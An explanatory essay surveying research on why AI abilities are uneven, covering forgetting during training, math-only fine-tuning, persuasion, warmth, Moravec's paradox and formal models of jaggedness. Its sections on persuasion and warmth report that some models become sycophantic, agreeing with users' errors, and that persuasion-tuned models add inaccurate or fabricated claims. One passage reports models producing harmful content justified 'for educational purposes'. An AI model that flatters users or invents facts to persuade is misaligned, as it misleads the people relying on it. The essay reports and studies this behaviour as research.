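*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates the capacity of modern language models at about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights could store 2 to 4 gigabytes. How full a model is depends on how much text it has learned from. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 1,900 tokens per weight for the small model and 37 for the large one, so the small one should be much closer to full.

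To see what happens when a network reaches its capacity, Marek and colleagues trained tiny networks, with 6 million weights, on English and then taught them Spanish while penalising any change in how they handled English. A network trained on only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing English. When networks of different sizes started out equally good at English, the larger ones forgot less. This trade-off comes from limited capacity, and only a larger network would remove it.

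Networks also forget skills they have the capacity to keep. In another experiment, a network with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort them, and finally do a variant of addition. Learning each new task wiped out the earlier skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because ordinary training rewards only the new task, so the algorithm freely changes weights that old skills depend on. Marek and colleagues then had the network generate examples of the old tasks before each new one, and mixed these into the training. The network kept all four skills, so a lack of capacity hadn't caused the forgetting.

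This remedy, known as replay, also works on a model that people use. Learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, made a small Llama model worse at science and general knowledge, but replay prevented nearly all of the loss. Changing the weights in smaller steps also helps, though training then takes longer. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing old and self-generated examples into a model's training to protect its chat, instruction following and reasoning.

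### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is a convenient test of whether training one skill weakens another, because developers train models on it so heavily. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies imitated a stronger model's worked answers, with or without its long reasoning. Another copy wrote its own answers and received a reward when the result was correct. The table gives the average score, in per cent, on four tests of each type.

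| Type of test | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for other reasoning after reward training, but their four scores average 51.0.)

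Imitation seems to have roughly halved the model's ability at simple tasks, while reward training improved everything. But in one of the simple tasks, HaluEval, the model has to answer yes or no to whether a text contains invented information. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, but the model that had imitated long reasoning scored 2.3 per cent. Lost knowledge can't explain a score so far below guessing. The model had probably stopped giving its answer in the form the marking program required.

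Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that the imitation training had also been too short. They used the same starting model and teacher, and after one pass through about 20,000 worked answers, they too found little benefit outside mathematics and some losses. They then continued for eight passes, and scores on many other skills fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Coding rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9, and HaluEval from 54.7 to 72.8.

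The quality of the worked answers mattered just as much. With poorer solutions, the coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent, and even the two mathematics scores dropped slightly. Training the same model to imitate mathematics solutions could therefore raise or lower its coding score by about 17 points, depending on the examples. Worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game also improved coding, apparently because the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly found that imitation training generalizes well when prompts are varied and the examples include worked reasoning.

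Some losses remained even with good examples and long training. InternLM2.5-20B, another model that Ren and colleagues tested, got worse at following instructions. Models also became more likely to produce harmful content, sometimes justifying it in their reasoning with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

Reward training can also weaken other skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection.

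| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

One model got worse at using tools and the other improved, whereas both should have got worse if mathematics inherently competed with tool use. The planning scores are also a reason for caution about the earlier gains from reward training. Huan and colleagues had scored the untrained Qwen model at 10.7 on the same planning test, compared with 54.3 here. With the higher starting score, reward training would have improved "other reasoning" by about 10 points instead of 21.

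Cheng and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on a mixture of 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 coding problems. Unsurprisingly, it did better at coding than the model trained on mathematics alone. It also did better at mathematics, scoring 46.2 per cent instead of 33.1 on a 2024 competition, although it was trained on about a tenth fewer mathematics problems. A trade-off between the two skills would have produced the opposite result, but there was only one run of each kind.

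### Why rewards usually do less damage

Cheng and colleagues explain these gains and losses by the strategies a model chooses. Let $S$ be the strategies that the training problems favour most, $V$ the strategies that work on a new problem, and $\pi_0$ the probability that the original model chooses from a given set. In an idealised version of reward training, the trained model chooses a working strategy with probability

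$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap V)}{\pi_0(S)} .$$

Suppose a model uses algebra 50 per cent of the time, searches through cases 30 per cent of the time and estimates 20 per cent of the time. Training then favours algebra and searching until the model stops estimating, and it keeps using the other two in the same ratio. If both algebra and searching work on a new problem, the model's chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 80 to 100 per cent. If only algebra and estimating work, it falls from 70 to 62.5 per cent. If only estimating works, it falls from 20 per cent to zero. The model still knows how to estimate but no longer tries it, so a larger network wouldn't help.

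Real solutions change in the same direction, but less extremely. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the Qwen model used an average of 3.2 different strategies before reward training and 2.7 afterwards. The trained model also used some strategies that hadn't appeared in the original 16 attempts, so training didn't only narrow its choices.

Training a model to imitate examples can change it more than training it with rewards, because the examples come from someone else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, and accepted any odd digit as the answer for an odd number. The network forgot more about clothing when it imitated arbitrary labels than when it was trained with rewards. The labels might require it to call a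 7 a 1, whereas rewards let it keep answering 7.

The researchers then worked out which correct labels were closest to the answers the network already tended to give. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than the one trained with rewards. So forgetting depended on how far training had moved the network's answers, and either method could keep that distance small. Distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in this experiment and 71 per cent in language models.

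In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reward training causes less forgetting than imitation in Llama and Qwen models, which they attributed to the models learning from their own answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model learned to answer science questions faster by imitation than by reward training, but imitation disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its older skills.

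### Between reasoning and social skills

Mathematics and coding are closely related, so training in one may help the other without helping a model deal with people. There is some evidence that social training can help with mathematics. *MARO* (2026) trained models on simulated societies in which several AI agents interact, and the models' scores in mathematics and instruction following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

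Even closely related skills don't always help each other. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model separately in six negotiation settings and tested each version in all of them. Practice carried over between two games about dividing items. Practice in a marketplace made the model very good there but had almost no effect elsewhere on average. Practice in scheduling meetings made it much worse at haggling over prices and negotiating job offers. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar imbalance in reasoning. Training in any of four subjects improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle skills hardly changed unless the model practised them directly.

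If technical training made models worse at understanding people, their fiction might suffer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. The clearest comparison was between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same network and differ mainly in R1's extra training in reasoning. The students preferred R1's story 43 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 27 to 58, so the extra training could have made the stories moderately worse, slightly better or no different. They preferred GPT-5, which has a reputation for reading "colder", to the older GPT-4o about 60 per cent of the time, but that could also be chance.

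A panel of AI judges preferred the reasoning model in 98 per cent of pairs, while human readers gave it 55 per cent of their votes. Researchers relying on AI judges alone would have concluded that training in reasoning greatly improves fiction. They could make the same mistake with any social skill that is too expensive to test on people. None of these experiments tested whether training in mathematics makes a model more or less persuasive.

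### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest study of what makes AI persuasive found that greater persuasiveness apparently came with lower factual accuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, a measure Hackenburg and colleagues used again in later contests between AI and human debaters. An AI with web search then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

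| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pre-training | 1.6 | More in models with identical post-training, no clear pattern in companies' own models |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.3, possibly chance | Up 4.9 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | 2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Down from 78 to 62 per cent in one version of GPT-4o |
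| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Down 12.5 points |

The figures for imitation and for choosing replies come from Llama models, whose persuasive effect was 7.3 points without either method. Choosing replies added much less to companies' own models, about 0.6 points on average. Tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.4 points.

Post-training and prompting mattered more than size. According to the study's fitted line, a model would need about 160 times as much pre-training to gain 3.5 points, the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. But the line is a poor guide to the companies' own models, because size had no reliable effect among them.

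When the researchers combined the most persuasive options, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI also made more checkable claims per conversation (22.5, compared with an average of 5.6), and a larger share of them were inaccurate (30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent). A typical participant therefore heard about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, compared with about five accurate and one inaccurate in the average condition.

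Telling a model to use more facts doesn't change its weights, and neither does choosing among its replies, so the model hasn't forgotten what it knew. More likely, it runs out of good facts when pressed to supply many and makes some up. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

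The trade-off doesn't seem to come from limited capacity either, since larger models with identical post-training were both more persuasive and more accurate. The system that chose replies scored them only on how persuasive they would be, so nothing in it discouraged falsehoods. The study didn't test a system that also rewarded accuracy.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar trade-off when they made models friendlier. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly without changing the facts. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

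Before this training, the models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistake. For example, if a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, a warm model might sympathise and agree. The paper's headline increase of 10 to 30 points is higher than these averages, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

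The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most of them evidently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. Three models that learned a cold, direct style from the same conversations stayed about as accurate or improved, so further training alone didn't cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

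Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up a human habit. People often soften the truth or tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, so human writing links warmth with agreement. If so, the models have inherited a trade-off from people without sharing their reasons for it. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they haven't shown that this would keep models both warm and honest. The title of their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, was more categorical than the published one, and they now say that other ways of making models warm might not have this effect.

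### Budgets, experts and teams

A developer's budget is the closest equivalent to a person's limited time, because computing power used for mathematics can't also be used for negotiation. But dividing it may weaken a skill only modestly. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training, the whole run raised the 2024 competition score by 19 points, and each doubling of computing power added about 4. A developer who halved the mathematics training to train something else would therefore lose only about 4 of the 19 points.

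Skills that models practise with people are harder to train at scale than skills a program can mark. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, a program could mark all 1.6 million of the model's answers. The system that chose persuasive replies learned from 56,283 conversations with people, or about 8,400 hours at the study's average of nine minutes each. A company with a fixed budget may therefore neglect persuasion because practice is expensive, even if its model has ample capacity for the skill.

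Developers can also design the network to reduce interference. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token, and training on mathematics mostly changes the experts that handle mathematical text. The separation is incomplete because all tokens pass through some shared parts of the network. The experts also needn't correspond to skills that a person would recognise.

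Using separate models prevents training in one skill from weakening another, because training one model doesn't change the weights of the other. A developer can copy a model, train one copy in mathematics and the other in conversation, and have a program send each request to the right one. People form teams of specialists for the same reason, but they can't copy a trained mathematician and train the copy in law. Two models still cost more to train and run than one, and they may do badly at work that needs both skills at once, such as explaining a proof to a sceptic.

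The persuasion study contains a simple team of this kind, in which a small model wrote the arguments and a much larger one picked the best. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can become as persuasive as massive ones. A Llama model with 8 billion weights did match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only when a version of GPT-4o chose its replies.

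A third model could fact-check each reply before it was sent, much as the researchers' AI did afterwards. Across the strategies in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Removing all seven or so inaccurate claims from the most persuasive conversations might therefore reduce their 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, or by less if the model replaced them with accurate claims.

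## Where the unevenness comes from and whether it is shrinking

Rival companies' AI systems tend to be strong and weak at the same things. Training on one skill can damage another, but that doesn't explain this shared pattern. Researchers have proposed four main causes: how long ago a skill evolved, how often a task appears in the training data, how easily a program can grade the results, and the lack of mental faculties that text hardly records. A developer can fix a shortage of examples fairly quickly, but a missing faculty may require a new kind of training or system.

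### The age of a skill

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that we sense and move without noticing the effort because our ancestors evolved these abilities over about a billion years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems difficult only because we are still bad at it. If so, an engineer starting from nothing should find algebra easier to build than walking.

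Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives two examples that fit Moravec's claim. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, but they couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Erdil's general claim is weaker than Moravec's, because he says only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI, not that one is the reverse of the other.

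Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the "growing chasm" essay, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the reversal. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, because those are boring. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

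The choice of which tasks to discuss could create a strong negative correlation even if the full set has none. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 from each of the other two groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

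Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of 1970s programs that reasoned about stacking blocks, and such programs work only where someone can write down all the rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which the evolutionary explanation counts among the old, difficult skills. So engineers may not be able to build abstract reasoning separately from those older skills.

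Vision is the clearest counterexample to Moravec's idea. It is far older than language, yet AI became much better at recognising objects in about 2012. The main ideas already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers lacked the computing power that graphics chips later provided. Recognising other people's feelings is presumably much older than algebra too, and models have beaten people on several written tests of it. Moravec's idea still explains why AI surprises us, since the effort a task takes us is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, but it doesn't predict which skill AI will gain next.

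### What the training data contains

A model trained by imitation should do best at whatever its examples cover well. This is hard to check with a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what data it was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on data he made himself.

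The data came from the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they run from 1 to 15. Bhatia turned the puzzle into a tiny language:

1. He gave it 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle.
2. He wrote each starting board as 16 symbols, followed by one symbol for each tile that moved.
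3. He had a conventional program, the "teacher", solve a million randomly scrambled boards, which produced a million sentences.
4. He trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in those sentences.

The model reads a starting board and predicts one move after another. Bhatia tested it on 3,000 unseen random boards. It made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by another route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, and a million is about one ten-millionth of that.

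Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board that was already solved, it again made several moves and lost. It assigned its early mistakes a probability of more than 97 per cent, so nothing in its output would have warned a user.

The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Most need at least 30 moves. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards has about a 72 per cent chance of containing none. Only three arrangements are solved or one move from solved, so the model almost certainly never started from any of them.

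Yet every sentence in the training data passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. The model had in effect seen such a position a million times, but always after a long string of moves and never written out at the start. Its skill depended on the form in which a position usually appears. This resembles the complaint that language models solve a familiar problem but fail when someone rewords it. People learn the puzzle in the opposite order, and anyone who can solve a scrambled board can finish one that needs a single move.

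The demonstration proves that sparse training data can produce uneven abilities even when no faculty is missing and no skills conflict. Adding a few thousand easy boards would probably fix this failure. The demonstration doesn't show how much of the unevenness in a large model has the same cause. Commercial models learn from far more varied material, and they write code in rare programming languages nearly as well as in common ones, which the number of examples alone wouldn't predict. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem wasn't in anyone's training data either. How far a skill generalizes beyond its examples seems to matter as much as how many examples there are.

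### What a program can mark

Reward training needs a score for each attempt. Narayanan contrasts chess, where a program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, with law, where nobody can score millions of arguments quickly and accurately. He suspects that the lack of automatic scoring and the gaps in human knowledge limit AI more than anything to do with biology does. An AI can't become superhuman at medicine by reasoning alone if the relevant medical facts are still undiscovered.

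The explanation fits the rapid progress in mathematics and software, but it has exceptions in both directions. AI beats elite debaters at persuasion, even though no program can grade a conversation. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports an exception in the other direction. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess puzzles that the player could win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for the board and the draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check.

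A program can check whether a chess position is legal in a fraction of a second, and the page already included a software library that does this. In further sessions, the researchers told the coding agent Claude Code that its positions were wrong, and it kept trying new ones by the same method without running the check. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may well have stopped making this mistake. But if being easy to check were enough to eliminate a mistake, this one should have been among the first to disappear. Either a developer has to build the check into training, or the model has to run it without being told to.

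### Faculties that leave little trace in text

Mineault and colleagues blame the chess failure on weak metacognition, because the model neither noticed that its method was failing nor changed course. They argue that models lack this and several other faculties because training data records what people did but not how they came to do it. A published proof omits the abandoned attempts, and an email doesn't record its writer's doubts about sending it. They call these hidden processes "cognitive dark matter", after the invisible matter whose gravity holds galaxies together.

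Their list also includes flexibility when the rules change, learning throughout life, leaping to a new explanation, social common sense and emotional intelligence. A teenager learns to drive in about a dozen hours, while a model needs retraining on huge amounts of data to take in something new. The standard test of flexibility is the Stroop task, in which people name a word's ink colour while ignoring the word itself, which may name a different colour. Rats and monkeys can do simplified versions. Allan (2026) reported in *New study reveals top AI models completely fail classic 'Stroop' psychological attention* that leading models did not pass.

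Companies may also overlook such weaknesses because they rarely test for them. Mineault and colleagues sorted the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published with three models in late 2025. They used an existing scheme that ranks mental functions by how far AI has mastered them. Almost all the benchmarks tested functions in the middle group, such as planning and logical reasoning. Two clear exceptions, a set of abstract puzzles and a simulation of customer support, tested functions in the least explored group. Large brain-imaging datasets have a similar bias, because they mostly cover vision and language.

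This explanation overlaps with the one about a shortage of examples, but the remedies differ. More 15-puzzle boards would fix Bhatia's model. If Mineault and colleagues are right, more text of the usual kind won't fix metacognition, and developers will need recordings of people thinking aloud and of their eye movements and brain activity. They suggest about 500 hours of such recordings as a first milestone. Nobody has yet shown that training on them would make a model's profile more even.

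Some items on the list already look doubtful. The paper, from August 2026, treats the leap to a new explanation as an ability that AI scientists would need for real discoveries. By December a model had found a construction that mathematicians had missed for decades. This is only one kind of discovery, in a field where results are unusually easy to check, but the ability can't be wholly absent. Visual perception was an obvious weakness of the 2024 models, but on some tasks Gemini models now do as well with pictures as with words, without any brain recordings. Lasting memory is the strongest case for a missing faculty. A deployed model's weights don't change as it works, so the lack comes from the system's design as well as its data.

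### A user who can't see the gaps

Two papers from 2026 express these ideas mathematically. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) takes the perspective of a user who knows how good a system is on average but not whether it will get the next task right.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at certain points, which are scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders unpredictably from point to point, as a particle does in Brownian motion. For a task at $x$, between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is then

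$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Within a gap of length $X$, it averages $X/6$.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the 8-metre gaps make up 80 per cent of the bridge's length, so the average gap beneath someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Similarly, users meet a system's weak areas more often than a simple average of its areas suggests. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. With $\lambda$ known points per unit of length, the average error is $1/(3\lambda)$, and a user who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the system only if that is below the largest error acceptable for the job.

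Doubling the number of supports reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer spans. In this sense, larger models improve without becoming less jagged. Gans adds that a user who has learned from experience to avoid a task won't notice when a new version of the model becomes good at it.

The result about larger models depends heavily on assuming that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who looks for failures and trains on them would put new supports in the longest gaps. Adding a support in the middle of each 8-metre gap leaves gaps of 2, 4 and 4 metres. The average gap is then 3.3 metres and the average gap underfoot is 3.6, so the excess falls from 36 per cent to 8. Gans discusses this kind of improvement separately and calls it regularity.

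Gans supports the model with earlier field studies in which AI helped consultants with some tasks and hurt them on others that looked similar. Those studies motivated the model, so they can't also test it. A test would have to measure how often users run into weaknesses, which depends on where their tasks come from. In the 15 puzzle, for example, someone who draws boards at random will almost never find the gap in Bhatia's model, but a beginner who starts with an easy board will find it at once. Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly.

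### Unequal training pressure

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look at the training process instead. Each training step changes a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its errors, and that direction helps some capabilities more than others. If $g$ is the slope of the training error and $\nabla C_i$ is the direction in which capability $i$ improves fastest, capability $i$ receives the share

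$$E_i=\frac{|\nabla C_i\cdot g|}{\sum_j|\nabla C_j\cdot g|}$$

of the pressure at that step. The shares always add up to 1. Shu and Wei measure jaggedness by the variance of the capabilities' total gains. This differs from the jaggedness index, because it involves no comparison with people and ignores where each capability started.

They assume that no step makes any capability worse, which excludes the forgetting that often follows imitation training. They also assume that each unit of pressure produces an amount of improvement between two fixed limits. Their two main results are that, under these assumptions, concentrated pressure must produce uneven gains, and that, with a fixed budget, more pressure on one capability lowers the minimum gain guaranteed to the others. The second result allows related skills to help each other, so it is compatible with cases where practice in coding improved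 mathematics.

The first result needs a stronger assumption than the paper makes. Suppose training has two steps, each with one unit of pressure. In the first, all the pressure goes to mathematics and yields one unit of skill. In the second, a quarter goes to mathematics and three quarters to writing, and pressure yields skill at twice the earlier rate. Mathematics has then received 1.25 units of pressure and writing 0.75, but both have gained 1.5 units of skill, so uneven pressure can produce equal gains. The result does hold if a unit of pressure yields the same improvement throughout training, but real training often brings fast gains early and slow ones later.

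Shu and Wei list five predictions, including that uneven pressure early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does, and that larger models trained for the same narrow goal should stay uneven. They illustrate the theory with a two-skill example on paper and leave measurements of real training runs to future work. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as one capability, since a different list would give different shares. Still, the theory is easier to test than most claims about jaggedness, because a developer could record the pressure during training and compare it with the finished model.

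### From simple errors to taste

Ethan Mollick has published his impressions of new models for years, which gives a rough record of how the gaps have changed. In April 2025, he called the best models "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that users needed expertise to know when to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he borrowed the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. Fixing such a weakness can suddenly make AI useful for a whole category of work, so usefulness may increase in jumps even when ability grows steadily.

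By June 2026, Mollick was describing general improvement on every task he tried, in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. In November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he judged Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It still had gaps, but they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

In his best example, Mollick asked the model to recreate a 1941 university course on European literature as something enjoyable. The poet W. H. Auden had taught the course, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The model researched all 35 major works, annotated the poems with Auden's published opinions, and had other AI agents criticise the text and check the facts. Mollick also checked the work himself, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the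 second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself.

This pattern fits two of the proposed causes. A program can check a date but not whether a website is dull, so reward training would improve factual accuracy first. The model's failure to notice the dullness also looks like weak self-monitoring, even though it had set up its own critics. Mollick considers a third possibility, that he hadn't said what he wanted. A human designer might have produced the same dull website from the same request.

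Mollick's tests included a business that was supposed to earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his students. He stopped before the business opened, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model could deal with customers and setbacks for a year.

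All this is one expert's opinion of how a model he had early access to performed on tasks he chose himself. There were no scores and no human competitors. His definition of general intelligence also leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, where some of the largest gaps may be. Stephen Downes, a researcher in online learning, found the demonstration convincing in his commentary on the post, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but couldn't afford to try the model on the same tasks.

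### How long a task models can finish

A series of scores on the same kind of task gives firmer evidence. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. According to Mineault and colleagues, that length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a factor of 240.

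They also compared it with the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio of the 80 per cent length to the 50 per cent length would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32 .$$

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had about this ratio. For models from GPT-4 to Mythos, it was about 0.2, which means the risk per minute falls as the work goes on. For people, it was 0.04. Mineault and colleagues conclude that people are much better than the models at catching and correcting their mistakes on long tasks, and that this gap hasn't narrowed since GPT-4.

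The ratio describes how gradually success declines as tasks get longer, not how high it is. People's success declines more gradually, but Mythos is ahead at the task lengths in the data. People completed half of the 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of the 16-hour ones. Assuming Mythos follows the average curve for recent models, it would complete about 87 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. If both curves are extended, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks of around 230 hours, which both would finish less than 2 per cent of the time. The human testers may also have given up on long tasks for reasons other than ability.

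The ratio would also stay the same if a single improvement had multiplied every task length by the same factor. This fits the view that one capability underlies many skills, at least within software. It doesn't show whether models have progressed equally fast in law, teaching or sales, where far fewer tasks have a known length and an agreed way of scoring them.

Scores can also make unevenness seem to grow when it hasn't. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* asked models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions and stopped when an idea was repetitive or incoherent. Stronger models varied more from question to question, which the paper treats as a kind of jaggedness. Suppose, though, that each model's ideas have the same chance of passing on every question. The standard deviation would be about 10.5 for a model that averages 10 ideas and about 35.5 for one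 that averages 35. Averages in the study ranged roughly between those two values. The spread more than triples, although neither model is better at any question than at another. Repeating each question many times would separate real strengths from luck.

### Gaps that close and gaps that move

A gap closes when AI reaches the human level on a fixed task and stays there. In chess, the standard case, a person working with a program played better than either alone for a while, which suggested that their strengths would keep complementing each other. A comment in *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* notes that this period was short and ended long ago, and that it hardly existed in go. The original ARC-AGI puzzles look similar, since the best models went from well below the human average to well above it within about a year.

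A gap moves when AI catches up on one test but people keep their lead on a harder test of the same ability. After models mastered the first ARC-AGI puzzles, researchers turned to harder sets, including one built from video games whose rules the player must discover. Mollick observes the same shift in everyday work, where AI's failings have moved from wrong facts to poor taste.

New tests alone can't show whether the total number of gaps is falling, because researchers base them on what AI still can't do. Suppose people lead on 100 tasks and AI catches up on 30 per cent of the remainder each year. After three years, people lead on only 34. But if designers publish ten new benchmarks every year, all drawn from the remaining tasks, each year's benchmarks will still show people ahead. Mineault and colleagues found signs of this turnover in tests. Those published for GPT-4 in 2023 included several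 of basic language and perception, but such tests had almost disappeared from the ones companies used by late 2025.

The remedy is to choose a list of tasks in advance, including some that nobody expects AI to find hard, and to test people and successive models on all of them. Forecasts are a poor substitute for such tests. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 prediction that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Systems that learn from data made that assumption obsolete. Optimistic forecasts have a mixed record too. Narayanan points out that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and many people are only now noticing them.

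If people's lead disappeared even on tasks that no developer had trained for, that would favour the view that one capability lifts everything. The steady improvement Mollick reports is weak evidence for this view. If gaps closed wherever companies spent money and could mark the results, but taste and judgement lagged for years, the explanation that companies buy skills one at a time would be more plausible, as would Kapoor and colleagues' claim of a widening chasm. Mitchell's view that AI has a pattern of its own would gain support if new models kept making mistakes as strange as those of Bhatia's puzzle solver. Poor taste is weaker support for her view because plenty of human experts have it too.
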